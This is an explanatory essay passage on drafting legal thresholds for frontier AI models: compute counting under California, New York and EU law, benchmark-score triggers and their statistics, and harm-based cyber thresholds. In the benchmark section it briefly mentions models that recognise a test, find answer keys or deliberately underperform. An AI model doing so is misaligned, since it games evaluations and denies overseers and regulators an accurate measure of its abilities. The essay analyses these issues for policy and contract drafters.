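In California and New York, a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", whatever it can do. In the EU, a model above 10^25 operations is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", unless the developer shows otherwise. A model below that threshold can still qualify because of its abilities, or because the European Commission designates it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the threshold in Article 51.

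The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins. It can then argue that the model does not match the most advanced models. It has the burden of proof, cannot rely on its safeguards as an argument, and must keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides. Because the threshold is fixed, the argument should get easier to make for a model just over it as the most advanced models improve.

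### A counting example

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses for each token, a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to produce an output and four to work out the corrections:

6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

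This is well below 10^26. But the developer also uses 25% more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well, and another 15% for synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models. Adding the full 40% brings the total to about 1.01 × 10^26, just over the American threshold.

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list does not mention generating synthetic data. If the compute used for that is excluded, the total is 9.0 × 10^25 and the model is not covered. California could argue that generating the data was part of the training run. The developer could reply that it was a separate job, like paying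 people to write textbooks. Both sides agree on what the model is and what it can do, so the case would depend on the counting rule.

The formula should count only active parameters, meaning those the model uses on each token. The Commission's version multiplies by the total number because it is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters in total, putting that number into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

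### What the Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines are more detailed than the American statutes. Under the guidelines, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts toward the 10^25 threshold, with some exceptions.

| Activity | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Repeating calculations to save memory |
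| Synthetic data | Generating private data, including samples the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Other models | Training models that the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model in order to distil it, or an auxiliary model that scores answers |
| Research and testing | – | Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments |

Under these rules, the developer in the example would have to count the computing power used to generate its synthetic data if it kept the data private. On a literal reading, it could take that 15% off the total by publishing the data. The example model would still be far above the EU threshold, but a smaller model could fall below it this way.

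A developer also cannot restart the count by renaming an updated model. The Commission treats all of the same developer's work on a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, so a model can cross the threshold months after its release.

Developers may choose their own method of estimation, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Developers can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved, instead of using the formula. In one worked example, the Commission assumes a share of 50%. If the true share were 40%, the total would be a fifth lower.

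Dow's patent failed because several accepted methods gave different answers. An auditor may still find it useful to have two methods, because she can check one against the other. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

Under the guidelines' indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, that would be about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model in the EU's top category becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. A company modifying the example model can therefore face a limit about ten times lower because the original developer kept its compute figure secret.

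The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third test as a high threshold that exempts most fine-tuning. That keeps the law from applying to small businesses, but compute is a weak guide to how much a modification matters, because someone could use very little of it to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons.

### Cost, revenue and users

SB 1047's cost floor used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". At the speed and 50% share used in one of the Commission's examples, training the model above would take about 57 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The bill would have covered the model at $2 an hour, when training costs $113 million, but not at $1.70, when it costs $96 million.

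Instead of the cost floor, an earlier version of the bill had a performance test, which would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because "or" joined this test to the compute threshold, it would have widened coverage to include efficient models that used less compute. The cost floor was joined with "and", so it narrowed coverage and exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

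New York's original RAISE Act also defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The 2026 amendments replaced this test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Revenue is easier to audit, and the law counts affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself up. But revenue, like the $100 billion profit test in Microsoft's contract, measures commercial success. A laboratory funded by investors could spend billions on training, sell almost nothing, and avoid the heaviest duties in both states.

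Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have suggested counting users. Developers would report monthly figures, and a model could enter the strictest category once it reached enough people, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A user count suits harms that grow with the audience, such as addiction or false medical advice, but it would miss a model that helped a single customer make a weapon.

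### How the proxy drifts

Compute was a better proxy for ability when developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, a February 2025 article from LexisNexis, said that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine compute thresholds.

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. It would then fall below the thresholds in both American laws, but not the European one.

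In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model inherits much of the large model's ability, but the compute used to train the large model doesn't count under the Commission's guidelines. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

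Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. A model well below the threshold may then solve problems that a larger one fails on its first try, but only training compute counts toward the threshold.

A threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, including some whose models are far behind the leaders. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months.

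California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may be needed to address them.

A definition can stay current without amendment if it changes with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. But someone has to rank the models to apply this definition, which brings back the difficulty of measuring ability.

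### Designing to the line

Drift happens even if nobody is trying to avoid the law, but companies can also design products to stay just below a threshold, as Nvidia did. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions, one for processing performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips, which was set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both, so the company sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

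A year later, the government replaced the data-exchange condition with new limits based on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power than the company's best chips but plenty of fast memory, which is useful for running AI models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

Nvidia followed the rules as written each time. The government had chosen measurements that a manufacturer could change without changing how useful the chip was for AI.

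AI developers have a similar opportunity. In the counting example, training the model 1% less would bring it under 10^26 and hardly affect its ability. A developer facing expensive duties might do this, or shift its spending from training to run time. The easier it is to stay under the threshold, the less an enforcer can infer from a model being under it.

### What catastrophe bonds accept

Insurers and governments sometimes choose a rough proxy on purpose. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and otherwise get it back with interest. A parametric catastrophe bond pays out based on a physical measurement, such as wind speed or air pressure, instead of the amount of damage. This means nobody has to inspect thousands of roofs, and investors don't have to trust the insured party's figures.

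Indirect measures carry basis risk, the risk that the measure does not match the harm it stands for. If a bond pays $100 million when the wind passes 120 miles an hour, it pays nothing for a slower storm that floods a city but pays in full for a faster one that crosses an empty coast. Payment on Jamaica's $150 million bond depends on a storm's location and central air pressure. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, but Jamaica received nothing because the pressure did not fall far enough. Hurricane Melissa, a much stronger storm, triggered the full payment in October 2025.

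Jamaica could accept a miss because it had other protection, including a reserve fund and insurance from a regional pool. A compute threshold likewise needs a second trigger based on capability, as in the EU's law or the early version of SB 1047. Developers also have more control over a compute trigger than Jamaica has over air pressure. They decide how much compute to use and usually report the figure themselves, while Jamaica cannot affect a hurricane's pressure and weather agencies take the readings.

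### Who can change the number

Governments have struggled to keep such thresholds current before. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

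California's legislature kept the number in the statute, so only a new law can change it. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the Department of Technology will advise from 2027 on redefining the law's scope, but the legislature need not follow its advice. The New York office that can make rules under the RAISE Act could probably clarify what counts towards 10^26 but not replace the figure, because agencies generally cannot override a definition in a statute.

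In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, a rule the statute empowers it to make. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it, normally within three months. This is faster than new legislation, but only if the Commission acts. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

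American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, collect public comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. They can skip steps for "good cause", and the government waived the usual 30-day wait for part of its October 2023 chip rules.

An agency also has to persuade the courts that it has the power to write the definition. Under the Chevron deference doctrine, federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. For example, Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won.

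The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court hearing the motor case today would probably decide for itself which of the two readings is better. It could do the same with a federal agency's definition of "frontier model" if the agency lacked clear authority from Congress to define the term. State courts reviewing California's or New York's agencies follow their own states' law.

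Congress can still give an agency explicit power to define a term, and courts should respect that, but Congress has to word the power broadly enough for the agency to change measures. If a statute only lets an agency adjust the number of training operations, the agency may be stuck with that unit after training compute stops tracking ability, as the export officials were with their obsolete unit. If Congress instead lets the agency regulate whatever models it considers dangerous, a court may object that Congress has delegated too large a decision.

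## Benchmark scores as triggers

A drafter who distrusts a count of training operations can attach the duty to a benchmark score instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers, so a score measures ability itself. But the same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, so a threshold of "scores at least 80%" is less exact than one of 10^26 operations, even though both look exact.

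### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long sessions.

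| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Suppose a customer agrees to pay its AI supplier more once the supplier's model "scores 80% on ARC-AGI-3", and the contract does not specify a harness. Every adapter run scored above 80% and every standard run scored below it, so each side can cite a genuine result from the organisation that owns the test to support its position.

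The customer would argue for 62.7%, the score from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) itself called that harness "official". The supplier would reply that customers can switch on the same features, so 99.9% is closer to what they are buying. ARC Prize treats the two results as measuring different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it.

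Trade usage would give a judge little help. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft testing guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". For a contract signed before September 2026, the lower figure is probably the better reading, because the standard harness was the official one. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both figures, so a later contract would be ambiguous and its purpose would matter more. If the clause is about danger, the higher figure is the better reading, since an attacker can use the adapter's features too. OpenAI would also look odd defending the lower figure after announcing 99.9% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

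Mixing the two setups can cause a further dispute. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison would trigger a clause that applies when a model scores "ten times as high as its predecessor", but on the like-for-like comparison Astra's score was only eight times as high.

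### What the clause has to fix

| Item | What to settle |
|---|---|
| Test version | The numbered release, and whether later corrections change past results |
| Task set | How many tasks count, and whether they are public or private |
| Tools and software | The harness, memory, code execution and internet access |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether a crashed run counts as a failure |
| Spending limit | Money, tokens or hours, per task or in total |
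| Grader | Who or what marks the answers, and against which key |
| Model snapshot | The exact saved version, its effort setting, and whether safety filters are on |
| Human baseline | Which people, with which tools, and how to combine their results |

A benchmark can change after a model has been tested on it, and the model's score can change as a result. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the group gave models ten times as many tokens. In January 2026 it found a fault in the grading of one problem and in the wording of another, and adjusted the scores of models it had already tested. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, and each was worth about two percentage points. A model could therefore miss a pass mark in December and meet it in January without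 any change to the model. The contract should specify whether such a correction reopens the result, and for how long.

The number of attempts allowed can matter as much as the pass mark. A model that solves a task half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Willison noted that OpenAI reported Astra's 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering software as a result "within four attempts". Technical failures also affect scores. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in 2025, 8 of the 48 problems ran into connection errors, and Epoch's rules generally required it to mark such problems wrong.

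A spending limit can unintentionally determine which harness counts. With a limit of $20,000 for the whole ARC-AGI-3 test, none of Astra's standard runs would qualify, but its adapter runs at high and maximum effort would.

A benchmark score can come mostly from the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined a test of AI agents that fetch and process data. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows and assembled the final answer. Claude and Kimi, two leading models, both scored 97.5, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also checked only the form of the answers and never compared the values with the correct ones. Under a clause with a pass mark of 95, the script would have qualified as a capable AI agent.

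*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar problem in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Just over half of its 571 records are unsafe. One common measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of records it flags that are actually unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the models in the study. Before signing, a drafter should try the clause on a program that obviously lacks the ability. If it passes, the test or the measure is wrong.

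A model's published score can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later, and 83% the next day. An 80% threshold "as published by OpenAI" would have been met, then unmet, then met again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the harness and the run. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published results for Llama 4 from an internal version rather than the released one, but its former chief AI scientist later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. A contract should rely on a signed, dated test report that identifies the checkpoint.

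ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes the baseline harder to beat. "Better than humans" would mean something different if a clause used paid experts instead, or let people write code as Astra did in one of ARC Prize's other setups.

### How hard the tester has to try

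Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving the prompts or adding tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of real software bugs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. An honest tester who stopped early would have reported about half the model's demonstrated ability.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the EU, recommends that testers always mark answers in the same way. It adds that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. For example, a customer choosing between suppliers needs the models tested under the same conditions, while a regulator who wants to know the most a model can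 do needs to see each model at its best, even if that means a different prompt for each one.

For a safety threshold, the clause should therefore specify a minimum effort rather than a single prompt. It could require a certain number of expert hours, the best harness publicly available on the test date, and a record of every change the testers tried. The governments' guidance recommends such a record and warns that testers can also take elicitation too far and fit the setup to the test. Testers can guard against this by developing prompts on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

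### What 156 out of 200 proves

Even a perfectly specified test leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a duty begins at 80%, the test has 200 tasks, and the model solves 156 of them, or 78%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks, is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.78 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.78 ± 0.057

The interval runs from about 72% to 84%. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a large pool, an interval calculated this way will contain the model's true success rate on the pool about 95% of the time. The true rate could easily be above or below 80%.

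A drafter can deal with this uncertainty in at least three ways. The last two columns of the table show the chance that a model triggers each clause if its true rate is 75% (the duty should not apply) or 82% (the duty should apply).

| The clause fires | Tasks solved to fire it | Result at 156 | Chance of firing, true rate 75% | Chance of firing, true rate 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the score is at least 80% | 160 | Does not fire | 6% | 80% |
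| Only if the lower bound is above 80% | 170 | Does not fire | Under 1% | 16% |
| Unless the upper bound is below 80% | 148 | Fires | 66% | Over 99% |

The clause that uses the score alone is the easiest to apply, and for models close to the threshold, its errors are split roughly evenly between false positives and false negatives. It also treats 8 correct answers out of 10 the same as 160 out of 200, although the smaller sample is much weaker evidence.

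The lower-bound clause puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the duty to apply. The model has to score 85% to trigger the duty, and a model whose true score is 82%, which is over the threshold, will fall short of that about five times in six. This would suit a contract in which the developer gains from the trigger, as OpenAI would have gained from AGI under its old terms with Microsoft, because the other party shouldn't lose a large sum to a lucky run.

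The clause based on the upper bound is a rule-out standard, under which the threshold counts as met unless the developer shows that it is not. The developer can show this only if its model solves no more than 147 tasks (73.5%), which gives an upper bound of 79.6%. At 148 tasks, the upper bound is 80.1%. OpenAI applied the same logic to GPT-5.3-Codex, but its framework contains no number for deciding when a level has been ruled out.

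The drawback of the rule-out standard is that a model with a true rate of 75% faces the duty two times in three. The developer can reduce this risk by running a longer test. A score of 78% on 2,000 tasks gives an interval of 76.2% to 79.8%, which rules out the threshold. With 50 tasks, the model would have to score 66% or less to rule it out. Under the lower-bound clause, a developer that wants to avoid the duty benefits from a short test instead. With 50 tasks, that clause would not trigger the duty until the model scored 90%. If there is no test, the duty applies under a rule-out clause but not under either of the other two clauses.

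A drafter does not have to use a 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side and may be stricter than the stakes justify. Given the nine-to-one ratio of harms from the discussion of merger cases, a 10% chance of error on the dangerous side is a reasonable starting point. An 80% interval leaves 10% on each side, and the developer could then rule out the threshold with 152 tasks instead of 147. This is only a rough translation, because a test's error rate differs from the probability that a particular model is dangerous.

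The clause should also name the formula. Under the Wilson interval, another common method, the developer could rule out the threshold with 148 tasks solved, and the lower-bound clause would require 172. If a model solved exactly 148 or 171, the parties would argue over which formula to use, much as Dow and Nova argued over how to measure plastic.

The formula also assumes that the tasks represent a wider population of tasks. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the contract covers only those 200 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the only uncertainty left is how much the score varies when testers repeat the run. A safety threshold nearly always concerns the wider population, because an attacker will not choose a target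 from the test.

A confidence interval does not account for error from a badly specified test. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores was 37 points, more than six times the margin of error in the example. Drafters should specify the test setup before they work on the formula.

### Saturated tests and leaked answers

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026 and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A threshold of 80%, chosen in 2025 because it seemed distant, would have been crossed within about fourteen months. Models improved enormously over that period, but the two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the tier's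 50 problems and removed 7. A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems that remained.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a test can no longer reliably separate the best models. It also notes that the field has no agreed working definition, so a contract that calls for replacing a test "once it is saturated" needs to define the term. A single threshold still works on a saturated test, since the duty applies to every strong model. But the test cannot support a second, higher threshold or show which of those models needs the most attention.

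Replacing the test is hard because the old threshold may not suit the new test. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, scored 3% on *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. If a contract replaced its FrontierMath test with this one but kept its 80% threshold, the duty would end for the model that had triggered it. The parties should run the old and new tests on the same models and set the new threshold from the results. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that even updating an existing test breaks comparisons over time unless someone retests the earlier models.

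Leaked answers make a model look better than it is. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, which allowed it to check for an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the other 20, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce. But the difference was not statistically significant, so a test this small could also miss a large advantage from leaked answers.

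Cybersecurity tests carry the same risk, because descriptions of old vulnerabilities are all over the internet. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the drop. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme to test models on data their developers have never seen, beginning with models that work with images. A contract can similarly require a third party to hold the tasks until the day of the test.

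Even with private tasks, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that if a model recognises a benchmark and finds the answer key, its score partly measures its skill at finding answer keys. A model can also underperform deliberately. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't correct for either problem.

### Predictable, but about the test

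Despite these faults, a score has advantages over a word like "significant". The developer can run the test during training and anticipate the duty. Testing Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than $50,000 per run, far less than a trial with several experts. If the specification is complete, a second laboratory can repeat the test and catch a mistake or a lie. *Open-World Evaluations* defends benchmarks on the ground that they need only be useful proxies for progress, not perfect ones.

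*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Publishing the tasks would help verification but also leak the answers. A third party that holds the tasks can resolve this conflict, provided an auditor can get access to both the tasks and the model.

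The more serious objection is that a score measures performance on a test, not the danger itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can give consistent scores while missing much of the ability it is supposed to measure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores depend on the testing procedure and are not fixed properties of a model. The scores were more valid for concrete kinds of harm than for harms that depend on context or values. This suggests that a score is a more promising trigger for a threshold on breaking into computers than for one on "manipulation".

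Even for cyberattacks, it is uncertain how much danger a benchmark score indicates. Anterola and colleagues used results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they considered the best public evidence of a model's ability to carry out a long attack, but they warned that these results do not directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

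High scores also deserve more trust than low ones. If a model does well on new, private tasks that a simple script fails, it very likely has the ability those tasks require. A low score might mean that the model is weak, but it might also mean that the testers gave up early, the connection failed or the model held back. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to triggering a safety duty than to excusing a developer from one. OpenAI did the opposite in February, when failing any one of its three hacking tests would have been enough to keep a model below High.

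A rule-out clause has the same weakness, because a developer can get a low score, and so rule out a dangerous capability, by testing for it badly. The clause should accept a low score only if the testers met the minimum elicitation effort and looked for signs of deliberate underperformance.

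## Thresholds defined by harm or by help given to attackers

A drafter can define a threshold by the danger a model poses instead of by a benchmark score. The clause can name a harm, such as extra losses from cyberattacks, or it can name the uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Either definition requires a judge to compare a world with the model to a world without it, and she can observe only one of them.

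### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by both harm and uplift, the help a model gives attackers, while OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do. The table is based on wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026.

| Framework | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
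| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Not specified |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Build zero-day exploits, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, with little or no human help | Not specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No cyber threshold, since Anthropic removed the category | – |

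Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, but each attack costs $50,000 in computing, and criminals can hire people to do the same work for less. The model meets OpenAI's High level because it has the ability. It may not meet Google's threshold, because criminals have no reason to use it, so it adds little expected harm. Conversely, a model that cannot break into anything might write scam messages so convincing that losses rise sharply, which would meet Google's threshold if fraud counts as a high-impact attack.

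OpenAI's wording is easier to test because an expert can watch the model attack a target. Google's wording requires someone to estimate what criminals will do and decide how much harm is "severe". Stelling and colleagues list "severe" among the words that frameworks use without measurable conditions. They recommend that a company state the maximum risk it will accept, giving both a probability and a severity.

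OpenAI may soon change the wording of its thresholds. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing Critical level to classify Astra.

OpenAI designates a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53, so California would most naturally enforce this text. Its third cyber tier repeats the Critical wording. Its second tier repeats most of the High wording but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so a model that helped only large criminal groups could reach High without reaching the second tier. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an auditor has no calculation to check.

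The two documents use almost the same capability wording for very different harms. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The other document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If OpenAI had calculated its capability levels from the harm, a financial threshold more than a hundred times lower should have produced lower levels. The levels are almost the same, which suggests that they rest on judgment about what sounds dangerous.

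### The arithmetic of expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common formula for comparing such thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI and scale the result by how openly the developer releases the model. The following figures are illustrative.

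| Case | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million | – |
| With AI | 1,500 | 3% | $5 million | $225 million | $125 million |
| With AI, more successful | 1,500 | 5% | $5 million | $375 million | $275 million |

If a duty begins at $200 million of additional harm a year, it applies once the success rate with AI exceeds 4%. The dispute is then about whether the rate is 3% or 5%, which nobody can observe. No criminal has used the model before its release. Afterwards, victims often don't notice or report failed attacks, and successful attackers don't disclose which software helped them. A laboratory can run simulated attacks, but 200 attempts would produce about 6 successes at the lower rate and 10 at the higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even a precise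 laboratory result might not match the success rate against real companies.

The release factor can also change the verdict. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, doubles the harm compared with public access through the developer's servers. At a 3% success rate, the model in the example would add $250 million instead of $125 million, and the duty would apply. A clause therefore has to specify which form of release the assessor should assume.

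The threshold also has to specify which attacks count. In their estimates, Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attacks that AI makes possible, not improvements in attacks that would have happened anyway. By that method, the example gives 500 extra attempts × 3% × $5 million, or $75 million. At 5% it gives $125 million, so the duty would not apply in either case.

### What the formula gives for cyberattacks

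Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to ten kinds of cybercrime, from phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. They started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add.

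| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
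| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with the $1 billion figure from SB 53. With public access, the total exceeds that figure in every column. On the middle estimate, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of public access to bring the total below it.

Anterola and colleagues present the figures as a first attempt. They chose the release factors without data and set the attack numbers so that the ten categories would add up to $500 billion. They also left out the help AI gives defenders. If defensive tools prevented three quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the $67.9 billion would fall to $30.7 billion.

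A more serious problem for a drafter is that a model's hacking ability hardly affects whether it crosses the threshold. In this calculation, a model that never completed a simulated attack on a company's network would still add $49.9 billion in harm through common crime such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms. A $1 billion harm threshold would therefore cover many models far weaker than the ones that worry the companies.

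The success rate for break-ins at larger companies is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues used 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. When they instead multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack, they got 8.4%. The lower rate would reduce the additional harm from these break-ins from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They acknowledge that the sevenfold gap is an open question. In a lawsuit, each side would hire an expert who preferred the method that supported its case.

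### Why biological weapons have no number

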